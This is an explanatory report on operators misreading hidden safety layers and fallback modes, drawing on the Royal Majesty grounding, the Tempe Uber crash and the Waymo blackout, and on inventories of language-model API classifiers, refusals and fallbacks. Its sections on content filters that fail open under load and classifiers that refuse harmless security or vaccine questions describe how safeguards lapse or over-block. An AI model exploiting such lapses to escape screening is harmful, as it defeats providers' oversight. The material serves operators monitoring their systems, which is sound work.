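# How well operators understand hidden safety layers and fallback behaviour in deployed AI systems

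## What hidden safety layers and fallback modes are, and how they surprise operators

Many automated systems have parts that intervene only when something goes wrong or looks as if it might. A car may brake by itself. An airliner's autopilot has modes with reduced functions for when it loses a sensor. A commercial language model, the program behind a chatbot, usually runs with automated checks that screen requests and answers, and some services send a request that fails a check to a weaker model. A *safety layer* is a component added around or inside a system to prevent harm. A *fallback* is what the system does when its normal function fails or is blocked.

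Operators can go months without seeing these layers and fallback modes at work, and some do not know they exist. Trouble starts when a layer acts, or quietly stops acting, and the operator carries on as before. This problem is older than modern AI. One of the best-documented cases is the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty off Massachusetts in June 1995. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the voyage almost minute by minute in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

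### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The ship left St. George's, Bermuda, at noon on 9 June for Boston, 677 nautical miles away, with 1,509 people aboard. The navigator had tested the bridge equipment before departure and found it in "perfect" condition. A GPS receiver worked out the ship's position from satellite signals, to within about 100 metres. The autopilot used that position to steer along a programmed track, correcting for wind and current.

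At 12:52 the cable to the receiver's antenna began to separate at the connector. Satellite data dropped out, returned at 13:09 for less than three minutes, and was then lost for the rest of the voyage. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, as Majesty Cruise Line, the ship's owner, had configured it to do. Dead reckoning starts from the last known position and adds the distance travelled, using the ship's speed and compass heading. It works well for a short while, but it does not properly account for wind or current pushing the ship sideways. The wind blew from the east-northeast, averaging about 16 knots over the last day, and pushed the ship west. Degani (2004), in *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*, estimates that the error grew by about half a nautical mile an hour.

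The change did produce four signals. The receiver gave a one-second burst of chirps, much like a wristwatch alarm. Its small screen showed "SOL", meaning it had no satellite solution, and "DR", for dead reckoning, in letters about an eighth of an inch high. A marker in the data it sent to the autopilot changed from valid to invalid. The receiver also closed an electrical switch that the installer could have connected to a loud external alarm.

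These warnings reached neither the officer on watch nor the autopilot. The receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge console, probably too far away for the officer to hear it, and the installer had never connected an external alarm. The autopilot's software did not check the validity marker.

That last gap arose partly because different companies built the receiver and the autopilot, Raytheon and STN Atlas respectively, and the industry's data standard gave them no agreed way to label a dead-reckoning position from this type of receiver. Raytheon's designers assumed that any device reading the data would check the marker. STN Atlas's designers assumed that a GPS receiver without satellites would send blank fields, stop sending, or repeat one position unchanged, and they equipped the autopilot to respond to each of those. STN Atlas said it had heard during the ship's construction that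 Loran-C, a radio navigation system with transmitters on land, would back up the GPS, but had heard nothing about dead reckoning.

The autopilot also had its own safeguard. It continuously calculated a dead-reckoning position and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver had also switched to dead reckoning, both devices were calculating position from the same compass and speed log, so their results would match however far the ship drifted. The hourly fixes on the paper chart did not help either, because the officers copied them from the GPS receiver.

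On the evening of 10 June the chief officer was watching for the buoy that marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. A radar echo appeared where the map display showed the buoy, at about the time he expected it. It was probably a different buoy, some 15 miles to the west, but the glare of the setting sun kept him from checking by eye. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy in the lanes. He told the master he had because, he later testified, he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He did not act when lookouts reported red lights to port and then blue and white water dead ahead.

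At about 22:20 the ship veered suddenly. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar and saw Nantucket Island less than ten miles away. He ordered hard right rudder, but the ship grounded at 22:25 before the helmsman could respond. The master had the GPS and Loran-C positions checked only after the grounding, and learned that the GPS was wrong by at least 15 miles. The ship was about 17 nautical miles west of its intended track. The NTSB says the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours, though its own clock times give about 33 and a half. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

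### What the officers believed, and the terms for it

The officers' testimony suggests that they knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant and had seen both on earlier trips. Now and then buildings ashore, the ship's own superstructure or the atmosphere disturbed the satellite signal for a few minutes. The crew called this "chopping". When it happened, the chirps sounded, the letters appeared, the radar map jumped about and the position alarm usually went off.

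From these episodes the crew had reasonably concluded that GPS trouble is easy to notice, but this was true only of partial failures. A disturbed signal makes the reported position jump, so it disagrees with the autopilot's own calculation and sets off the alarm. When the signal was lost completely, dead reckoning took over and produced smooth, plausible positions. This fallback removed the symptom the officers had learned to look for, so the worse failure was harder to notice.

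A *mental model* is an operator's working idea of what a system contains and how it will behave. The officers' model fitted chopping but not a lasting loss of satellites. A *mode* is a state of the system in which the same input produces different behaviour than it does in another state. The Royal Majesty's autopilot was instructed throughout to follow the programmed track. This instruction kept the ship on the track when the autopilot used satellite positions, but let the ship drift sideways off it when the positions were dead-reckoned.

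*Mode confusion* occurs when an operator believes the system is in one mode while it is in another. *Automation surprise* occurs when the system does something the operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. On the Royal Majesty, the confusion lasted a day and a half, and the surprise came only in the final minutes. Long confusion without any surprise is dangerous because nothing prompts anyone to check the system again.

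Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, did much to establish both ideas through research on airline pilots. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, reported to NASA on how pilots work with flight-management computers, including an experiment on what pilots knew about them. Their later paper, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, describes the demands that flexible automation places on operators, who must know about each added mode and keep track of one more state while they work. Designers who add modes without helping operators with either task should expect new kinds of error.

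A *mode error*, a narrower term than mode confusion, is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the system is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, treats this as a joint breakdown of person and machine, because it requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system that responds differently to the same input. The NTSB cites the case of an Air Inter Airbus A320 that flew into a mountainside while approaching Strasbourg in January 1992. The crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the control unit was in its other mode, so they set a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute. The two displays looked almost identical.

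The Royal Majesty's officers set the autopilot correctly and left it alone, but the meaning of their settings changed without their knowledge. This is probably the closer parallel for someone who runs a language model service, where the same request goes out before and after a fallback but something different answers it. That is an inference from one field to another, and it is limited because the officers had lookouts, a depth sounder and a second navigation system available, while a developer may have only the answers to go on.

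Researchers disagree about where such failures originate. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, describes two fundamentally different approaches in the literature. One measures the individual's thinking against a norm, and the other studies how people and machines make sense of a situation together. The first tends to lead to more training and discipline, and the second to changes in equipment and teamwork. The Royal Majesty case fits the second approach better, because three watch officers and a master missed the same two abbreviations over nine successive watches, which is hard to blame on one careless man. But a design fault does not explain why an officer reported a buoy he had not seen, and the NTSB's finding of probable cause cited both the officers' overreliance and the design of the bridge system.

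### Who the operator is

In human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, an operator is the person at the controls. In the language-model industry, the word can also mean a customer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls a business or developer that builds a product on its models an operator, and the person who types into that product a user. The word has long been ambiguous in shipping too, where the NTSB uses it for both the person on the bridge and the companies that operate vessels.

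Here, an *operator* is a person who runs, supervises or configures a deployed AI system. Operators include pilots, drivers, clinicians who supervise diagnostic tools, and developers who build on a model's API. A company is not an operator, though its staff may be. The *provider* is the organisation that builds the system and decides what safety layers it contains.

Calling both pilots and developers "operators" hides a difference in how closely they watch their systems. A ship's watch officer sits in front of the display for four hours at a time, while a developer may configure a service once and not look at it again for weeks. The developer may well miss a warning that the officer would see, so each finding from the bridge or the cockpit needs checking against that difference before it is applied to developers.

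### Four things that can be hidden

The Royal Majesty case illustrates four meanings of "hidden" at once. The right-hand column of the table below gives invented examples from current technology. The *safety classifier* in the first row is an automated check for whether an input or output falls in a restricted category.

| What is hidden | On the Royal Majesty | In an AI service or a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
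| That a layer exists | The autopilot's maker did not know that the receiver could fall back to dead reckoning | A developer builds on a language model without knowing that a safety classifier screens every request |
| That it has just acted | A one-second chirp in the chart room marked the change | A service passes one request to a weaker model and returns the answer in the usual format |
| What it changed | The console showed dead-reckoned positions exactly as it had shown satellite positions | A developer learns that a filter edited an answer, but not which sentences it removed |
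| That it has stopped working | The position alarm could no longer sound | Mud covers a car's camera, the automatic brake drops out, and the dashboard looks the same |

A *silent intervention* occurs when a layer changes the system's behaviour without giving the operator any sign. When the receiver switched to its fallback, it chirped once and left two small abbreviations on a screen, but the change was effectively silent to the officer at the console.

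Operators can learn from a manual that a safety layer exists, but only from the running system can they learn that it acted ten minutes ago or broke this morning, so the two gaps need different remedies. In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, Mauro similarly distinguishes two main causes of surprise, inadequate mental models and inadequate information about the state of the automation, and argues that no single remedy can deal with both. The Royal Majesty's crew had both problems. They lacked information because the console looked the same in either mode, and the NTSB thought it likely that they did not know the limits of the position alarm, a gap in their mental model that training could have closed.

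It also matters who a safety layer or fallback is hidden from. The owner had chosen the dead-reckoning fallback when it configured the receiver, but the company whose autopilot depended on the receiver did not know about it. AI services often have a similar chain of suppliers, in which one company provides the model, another hosts it and the customer adds its own filters. These companies probably share such knowledge no better.

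*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that many of the most consequential failures in deployed AI are plausible rather than spectacular, and arise across several components rather than in one bad output. The grounding fits that description closely. The article is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common such failures are, so it supports the likeness between the fields but gives no measure of its scale.

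### Activation and fault, fail open and fail closed

An *activation* occurs when a safety layer acts as designed, and a *fault* occurs when the layer or the system it guards fails to work. On the Royal Majesty, the parted cable was a fault, and the switch to dead reckoning that followed was an activation. An activation can be unwelcome even when nothing has broken. For example, a classifier that blocks a chemistry teacher's harmless question has produced a *false positive*, meaning that it acted on a harmless case.

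The position alarm is harder to classify because no component had failed, but its design left it unable to detect this one condition. For anyone relying on it, the result was the same as a fault. The depth alarm was a simpler case of a safeguard that was out of action. The crew normally set it to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, and set it to zero in harbour to stop it sounding constantly. Investigators found it at zero after the grounding. The NTSB estimated that the usual setting might have given the second officer up to 40 minutes' warning.

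To an operator, a fault can look the same as the activation of a safety layer or fallback. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB, 2024) describes a ship under pilotage on which one of three GPS units began to give wrong positions, probably because of an antenna malfunction. No fallback was announced. The chart display, the radars and the identification system all took their position from a single input, so the officers saw a steady, believable position on the screen and no second position to contradict it. The pilot noticed that a navigation light was showing red where it should not have been, and ordered a change of course. The ship passed less than 200 metres from a reef that vessels normally clear by about 1,500 metres.

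A louder warning does not stop a system from using its fallback. The Nautical Institute's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* (2025) describes a passenger ferry travelling at night when several alarms signalled a GPS fault during a change of watch. The electronic chart and one of the radars kept estimating the position by dead reckoning, as the Royal Majesty's receiver had done thirty years earlier.

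Designers also choose what happens when a safety layer itself breaks. A system that *fails open* carries on without the layer, and a system that *fails closed* stops. Operators tend to notice the fault if the system fails closed but miss it if the system fails open. For example, if the classifier in front of a language model crashes, a service that fails closed refuses every request, and its operators hear from angry customers within minutes. A service that fails open answers every request unscreened, and its operators may think it is running unusually well.

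That is an argument for failing closed, but only where stopping is safe. A ship in a traffic lane or an aircraft on approach cannot simply stop, and a hospital may be better off with a degraded tool than with none. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend failing closed in one situation, when an AI system cannot establish where an instruction came from. Waiting usually does little harm in that case.

If the Royal Majesty's receiver had sent blank fields when it lost the satellite signal, as STN Atlas expected, the autopilot would have switched to its own dead reckoning and highlighted the change on every navigation and radar display on the bridge. The ship would have drifted in much the same way, but the officers would have known from the first afternoon that they needed to check their position by other means.

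## Listing the safety layers and what each does when it acts or fails

STN Atlas had prepared the Royal Majesty's autopilot for three ways a GPS receiver might behave without satellites, but the receiver behaved in a fourth way. An inventory of safety layers is an attempt to find such unanticipated behaviour before it matters. It lists every component that can stop, change or redirect the system's work, and records what each one does when it acts and what happens when it fails. Making an inventory is slow, mostly because the answers are spread across several companies' manuals and some aren't in any manual.

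### Five questions for every layer

The easiest way to find the layers is to trace one piece of work through the system. In a language-model service, that means following a request from the user's keyboard to the model and the answer back to the user, stopping wherever something other than the model could interfere. In a car, it means following a signal from the sensors to the brakes. At each stop, the person making the inventory answers five questions.

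1. *Who controls the layer?* This covers who can adjust it or switch it off, and whether anyone tells the operator when that happens.
2. *What sets it off?* The answer should include the modes in which the layer works at all.
3. *What does the operator see?* What counts is the screen or log that the operator actually looks at. The Royal Majesty's receiver displayed its warning in the wrong room.
4. *What happens next?* The system may stop, hand over to something else, or wait for a person.
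5. *What happens if the layer itself breaks?* It may fail open or fail closed, and the operator may or may not be able to tell.

A fallback gets its own row because it can fail too. Where the documentation gives no answer, "unknown" is a useful entry because it shows the operator what to ask the provider. Each row also needs a date and, where a harmless test is possible, a note of what happened when someone deliberately triggered the layer. The last step is to compare the rows in pairs, because one layer may disable or trigger another, or both may depend on the same people or machines.

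Developers whose programs exchange requests and answers with a model through a programming interface, or API, usually don't watch the exchanges themselves. They use monitoring software, which often checks the HTTP status code, a three-digit number that comes with every reply on the web. A code of 200 means success, codes in the 400s mean that something was wrong with the request, and codes in the 500s mean that the server failed. A safety layer's action will probably show up on a monitoring dashboard if the layer reports it with a 400, but may not if it reports it with a 200.

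### The inventory for a language-model service

The rows below come from three companies' current documentation: Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* and Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which covers the OpenAI models that Microsoft offers on its Azure cloud. A real service would probably have only some of these layers, plus any its developers had added. A *tool call*, in the last row, is a model's request to run a program or take some other action outside the conversation.

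| Layer | Who controls it | What sets it off | What the operator sees | What happens next | If the layer itself breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety classifiers | Anthropic | A request or a half-written answer in a restricted area | HTTP 200 with the stop reason "refusal" | The request ends, unless fallback is on | The page gives no answer |
| Anthropic's server-side fallback | The developer turns it on; Anthropic recommends the substitute model | A refusal by a classifier | An answer that names the model that wrote it | The substitute answers | The refusal comes back |
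| OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards | OpenAI | Suspicious traffic beyond a threshold | An error with the code cyber_policy | One user or a whole organisation may lose access | The page gives no answer |
| Microsoft's content filter | Microsoft; the customer sets how strict it is | A prompt or answer in a filtered category | HTTP 400 for a prompt; HTTP 200 with a note for an answer | The answer is missing or incomplete | It fails open, with HTTP 200 and an error note |
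| The operator's own check on tool calls | The developer | Whatever rule the developer wrote | Whatever the developer chose to log | A block, or a wait for human approval | OpenAI advises failing closed |

Two answers in the last column are empty because a developer cannot learn from either page whether the classifiers fail open or fail closed. The two faults require opposite responses, so the developer needs to know which one to expect.

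### Refusals in Anthropic's interface

Anthropic runs safety classifiers on six of its current models. When a classifier declines a request, the API sends a normal HTTP 200 reply with the stop reason "refusal" and a category if one applies. The named categories are cyber harm, biological harm, work on competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and a general one for other parts of the usage policy. The answer is either empty or cut off partway, and Anthropic tells developers to discard partial answers. In a batch, where requests are submitted together for later processing, a refused request is still labelled "succeeded".

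Monitoring software that counts errors would therefore not flag a service that refused every request. Anthropic warns developers about this and advises them to record every refusal and every answer from a fallback model as separate events, and to set an alert on the gap between the two counts. A widening gap means users are getting refusals with no second attempt.

Invoices are an incomplete substitute for a count of refusals. Anthropic charges for a refusal that comes before any output in three of the five categories, where it measured few false positives as of September 2026. It does not charge for such refusals in the cyber harm and general categories. A team that watched only its spending could notice a run of refusals about biology and miss a longer one about network security.

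Models also decline some requests without any classifier. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide Anthropic published for developers in June, distinguishes these refusals from those made by classifiers but notes that both return the same stop reason. The category identifies which classifier acted, but it can be blank, so a developer may sometimes be unable to tell which part of the system declined the request. The model's own refusals are worth a separate row in the inventory because rewriting instructions to change the model's behaviour may have no effect on a classifier.

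### Fallback that the developer must turn on

Anthropic's models can fall back to another model, but on the API this happens only if the developer enables it in the request. The developer can choose the substitute that Anthropic recommends for each category or list up to three models for the API to try in order. Fallback can't be enabled for a whole account or session, as Bricken and colleagues point out, so every piece of code that builds a request needs the setting.

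The fallback setting is easy to leave out of some parts of a program. A "try again" button often builds its own request, and if the developer left the setting out there, requests that have already failed once have no fallback. Subagents, the helpers that an AI agent starts for parts of a job, do not inherit the setting. When one subagent does fall back, the others stay on the original model, so the finished work may come from two models of different ability. Anthropic advises against controlling fallback with a single flag for the whole program, because the flag can get out of sync and leave a request without fallback.

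The fallback runs only when a classifier refuses a request. The name may mislead engineers, who commonly use "fallback" for a backup during an outage. If the requested model is overloaded, over its rate limit or has a server error, the API returns that error to the developer without trying the substitute model.

The fallback model has its own *rate limit*, which caps how much work a customer may send to it in a given time. If the model has reached that limit or is overloaded, the API skips the attempt and returns the original refusal, along with the name of a model to try directly. Anthropic tells developers to plan the fallback model's limit for the number of refusals they expect, "or fallbacks degrade to refusals under load". A test with one request would not expose this fault, because it appears when many refusals arrive together.

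Anthropic recommends no substitute for requests that try to extract the model's reasoning, and tells developers to change the prompt instead. Server-side fallback is unavailable for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smallest current model with classifiers, and for batches. A batch request that includes the fallback setting produces an error.

Even a successful fallback can change settings as well as the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepts a setting that controls when it reasons between tool calls, but Claude Sonnet 5 does not. Under the newest version of the fallback feature, a request with that setting runs with reasoning turned off entirely if it falls back from Sonnet 5.5 to Sonnet 5. Later requests in the same conversation may also go straight to the substitute. The inventory entry for a fallback should therefore include both the substitute model and the settings that change with it.

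These details also go out of date quickly. In June, Bricken and colleagues listed three categories of refusal and told developers that a refusal before any output cost nothing. They also wrote that an early switch of models left no marker in a streamed answer, which arrives piece by piece. According to Anthropic's current page, there are now five categories, Anthropic charges for some refusals before any output, and a marker for the switch appears at the start of the streamed answer.

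### Suspensions in OpenAI's interface

OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards can block all of a customer's requests to a model, whereas a classifier that declines a request affects only that request. The safeguards apply to models that OpenAI classes as High or Critical for cybersecurity under its own risk framework, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the model, and requests then return an error with the code cyber_policy.

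How many people lose access depends on whether the developer attached a *safety identifier*, a label unique to each end user, to its requests. If it did, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may cut off the entire organisation, and harmless requests could then fail because of what another user of the same product sent earlier.

OpenAI does not store the content of requests from customers with zero data retention. For these customers, it also blocks individual requests, and the error may arrive partway through a streamed answer. The same error code can mean either that one request was too suspicious or that the customer has lost access for days. On its page, OpenAI mentions a seven-day period and directs appeals to its support staff. An operator who knows only the code might keep rewriting prompts when the problem is lost access.

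OpenAI's design is easier to notice than Anthropic's because an error triggers ordinary monitoring, but a single activation of OpenAI's can do far more damage to a customer's service. An inventory for an OpenAI product therefore needs to record whether the safety identifiers are in place and who would write the appeal.

### Microsoft's filter and what happens when it is down

Microsoft's filter checks prompts and answers. Its main classifiers cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, at four severity levels. A blocked prompt returns HTTP 400. A filtered answer returns HTTP 200 with a note that the filter ended it, so monitoring that counts only errors would miss filtered answers.

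If the filter is down or cannot finish in time, "your request still completes without content filtering". This is Microsoft's current wording, and it is nearly the same as in the November 2025 version. The reply again carries the code 200, and the only sign of the failure is an error note in the reply's content_filter_results field. A developer whose program extracts only the text would not know that the answer was unfiltered.

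The phrase about time means that a slow filter counts as a broken one, so unfiltered answers might become more common under heavy load, even without an outage that Microsoft would announce. This is an inference from the documented rule, and the page gives no figures for how often it happens.

Microsoft tells developers to check for the error note. A developer who prefers to fail closed could withhold every answer that carries the note, but would then lose the service whenever the filter is slow. The November 2025 version of the manual left the final "s" off the name of the part of the reply that holds the note. This may have been a typo in the manual, but a program that used the wrong spelling would never find the note and would report no error.

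Customers can choose which severity levels the filter blocks, but need Microsoft's approval to turn blocking off. The person who chose the levels may have left the company by the time someone else has to explain a strange refusal. The filter also does not apply to audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text, so a voice service may have an unfiltered step followed by a filtered one.

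### The operator's own checks, and layers that set each other off

Developers also add safety layers, which should be the easiest to describe because the developer wrote them. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises checking every proposed tool call against the approved scope, denying unauthorised calls, and pausing ambiguous or risky ones for a person to review. If the check is unavailable, the agent should stop. This is the opposite of Microsoft's choice, and the difference may be justified because running an attack tool on the wrong network is usually worse than returning an unfiltered paragraph.

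Safety layers from different owners can interfere with each other. *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction* (Rota, 2026), a May 2026 post on Microsoft's support forum by a developer of vaccine-information voicebots, describes one such case. The bots answered "Are vaccines safe?", but Microsoft's filter blocked callers who had heard that vaccines cause autism and asked whether it was true. Each block returned an HTTP 400 error, which triggered the bots' own fallback at a point where the developers had not expected it. Someone watching only the voicebot would have seen it switch to its backup routine and might have looked for a crash.

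This is one developer's account, and the forum replies treated the blocks as false positives without examining the logs. The chain of events is still plausible because it follows from the documented behaviour. The voicebots' inventory would have needed to link the row "blocked prompt returns an error" to the row "an error starts our fallback".

One layer can also override another. On Azure, when a customer builds an agent on a model, Microsoft replaces the model's safety settings entirely with the agent's. An administrator who tightens the model's filter may therefore, without realising it, change nothing for people who use the agent.

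### The Tempe crash

Safety layers also cancelled each other in a crash in Tempe, Arizona. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. Uber's software was driving, and one operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes three things that could have stopped the car: Volvo's built-in emergency braking, the braking in Uber's software, and the operator.

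Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking worked whenever a person drove, but switched off automatically whenever Uber's software took over. Volvo and Uber gave two sensible engineering reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands.

Uber's software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and after each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not work out where she was going. It did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation needing braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking.

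In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during this time. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently when there was no need. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit. It sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown; by design, it did not brake as hard as it could to reduce the force of the impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

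Each of these layers relied on another. Uber had turned off Volvo's braking while its own software drove, and had restrained that software because the operator was supposed to handle emergencies. The operator was looking down towards her phone, as she had been for about a third of the time the car was moving. About 19 minutes earlier, the car had sounded an alert before a routine handover, and she had taken control within three seconds. It had no audible signal for the start of an emergency.

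The NTSB ruled out the operator's knowledge of the automation as a factor. It found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also faulted Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators inadequately and doing too little to prevent complacency. The crash is therefore good evidence that one safety layer can keep another from working, but it gives little reason to think a better briefing would have saved the pedestrian's life.

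Volvo later simulated what its own system would have done. The car would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. It would have missed the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably generous, because Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could help with pedestrians. Even so, the NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of redundancy without fully replacing it. Uber afterwards made Volvo's systems available while its own software drove, and allowed that software to brake as hard as its limit permitted even when braking could not prevent a crash.

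The question about what triggers a layer must also cover the modes in which the layer works. An inventory entry of "emergency braking: fitted, always on" would have been wrong for the test driver, though correct for a family that bought the same Volvo model.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis were already designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. The cars occasionally ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

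The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind, and some waiting cars added to the jams. Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), city officials at a March 2026 hearing cited more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve manually, and an ambulance delayed for 40 minutes. Only 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so the 1,500 figure probably counts some cars more than once.

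KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 70 remote staff for a national fleet of about 3,000 cars. How many were on duty is unclear, and according to the SFCTA account, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of staff to cars. An example with invented rates shows how abruptly such an arrangement can fail. Suppose 70 people each take 30 seconds to settle a request, so that together they clear 140 a minute. At 130 requests a minute, the cars hardly wait. At 200 a minute, an increase of about half, the queue grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, a new request has 600 ahead of it and waits more than four minutes, during which the stopped car can block a junction.

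According to Waymo, the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. The Royal Majesty's officers had been similarly reassured by short losses of the satellite signal. In both cases, people had experience of the fallback, but only in conditions it could handle.

The fallback failed closed, since a car that got no answer stayed where it was. This is safe on a quiet street, but a car stopped in a traffic lane may delay a fire engine. The city's emergency services could not easily get the cars moved. KQED reported that one 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's phone line for first responders. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from the cars had also slowed its answers on that line. The surge thus overloaded both the confirmation check and the emergency line, which might look like separate safeguards in an inventory.

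Waymo has since updated its cars' software to give them information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it also means that a person checks fewer of the cars' decisions. The update is another change to what triggers a safety layer, so an inventory of the layers would need to include it.

The comparison with a language-model service is an inference, but the two systems work in similar ways. Anthropic's fallback model has a rate limit, Waymo's staff also had limited capacity, and demand for either fallback peaks when many requests run into the same problem. An inventory should therefore record how many activations the fallback can handle at once and what else uses the same capacity.

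### How often an operator will meet a safety layer

An operator with a complete inventory may still want to know how often any of it will matter. A simple calculation gives a first answer. If a safety classifier declines a proportion *p* of requests, and each request is independent of the others, the chance of meeting at least one refusal in *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At an illustrative refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, the chance of at least one refusal in a session of 100 requests is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or 4.9%. Over 20 such sessions, about a month of working days, the chance is 63%, so even this low rate would affect most regular users.

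The weak point is the assumption that refusals are independent, because they depend heavily on the topic and people tend to ask about the same topics every day. Anthropic says that harmless work in cybersecurity, the life sciences and machine learning can set off its classifiers, so a security consultant is likely to trigger them more often than a travel agent.

Suppose that 1,000 operators send 2,000 requests each, and that the classifier declines 1,000 of the 2 million, again 0.05%. If the refusals are spread at random, about 632 of the operators see at least one. Suppose instead that ten operators work in computer security and have 5% of their requests declined, while the other 990 have none declined. The total is still 1,000 refusals and the average is still 0.05%, but no operator has that rate. Each of the ten sees about 100 refusals, and a session of 100 requests from one of them has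 a 99.4% chance of including at least one.

Refusals also cluster within a session. A refused request stays in the conversation history, and Bricken and colleagues warn that resending it to the same model triggers the classifier again. An agent and its subagents can collect several refusals in a single turn. If every session with any refusals had five, then at the same average rate only 1% of sessions would have any, and the chance of seeing a refusal in 20 sessions would fall from 63% to 18%. Clustering would surprise fewer operators but disrupt their work more.

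The operator's own design can concentrate refusals further. Anthropic says that telling the model to write out its reasoning can cause a refusal, and a developer who puts that instruction in a template sends it with every request. The same questions failed each time on several of the vaccine voicebots. If OpenAI suspends a whole organisation on its interface, every request to the model fails, whatever the request contains, until access returns.

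A provider's average rate is therefore a poor guide for any particular operator, and so is an operator's own record of no refusals. After 2,000 requests without a refusal, a developer can be 95% confident that the true refusal rate is below about 0.15%, but only for similar requests, so the figure no longer holds once the company signs its first customer in computer security.

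## Predicting where operators will misread the system

Operators act on what they believe each safety layer does, which may differ from what the inventory records. An analyst can compare the two on paper, before anyone runs the system, and list the situations in which an operator is likely to be wrong.

### Comparing two diagrams

The method starts with a *state machine*, a diagram of the machine's modes with arrows between them. Each arrow is labelled with the event that causes the change, such as a button press, a lost signal or a timer running out. The analyst then draws the operator's mental model in the same way, using only events that the operator can see or cause. If a mode change leaves no sign on the operator's screen, this second diagram cannot include it.

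The analyst starts both diagrams in matching modes, feeds them the same events in every possible order, and notes each point where they differ. With three or four modes, this takes an afternoon by hand. For larger systems, a *model checker*, a program that explores every combination of modes the two diagrams can reach, does it faster and without lapses in attention.

Asaf Degani, who also studied the Royal Majesty grounding, developed a version of this comparison with Michael Heymann. They distinguish three kinds of mismatch:

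- In an *error state*, the operator's diagram is in one mode and the machine is in another. The Royal Majesty's officers believed they had satellite positions while the receiver was on dead reckoning.
- In a *blocking state*, the machine can make a change that the operator's diagram lacks. The autopilot's designers had no arrow for a receiver that switched to dead reckoning and kept sending positions.
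- In an *augmenting state*, the operator's diagram contains a change that the machine cannot make. Anyone who expected the position alarm to sound that night was relying on an arrow that did not exist.

A blocking state often leads to an error state, because after the machine makes a change that is missing from the operator's diagram, the diagram shows a different mode from the one the machine is in.

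### An autopilot that cancelled its own limit

In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, the computer scientist John Rushby (2002) used a model checker on a surprise that NASA researchers had seen in a simulator study. In that study, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

One crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet and received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain dialled in 5,000 feet, which armed the autopilot's altitude capture, the function that stops a climb at the chosen height. He set a climb rate of about 2,000 feet a minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he pressed a button to make the autopilot climb at a constant airspeed instead. Three seconds later the autopilot switched by itself to a mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly, and this disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second after that,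 the captain turned the climb-rate wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute.

Turning the wheel took the autopilot out of its levelling-off mode. Capture was also disarmed, so nothing limited the climb. As the aircraft went through 5,000 feet, the captain remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. His diagnosis was wrong, because capture had armed correctly and then disarmed itself. The only sign of this was that the letters "ALT" had disappeared from a small window on the mode display.

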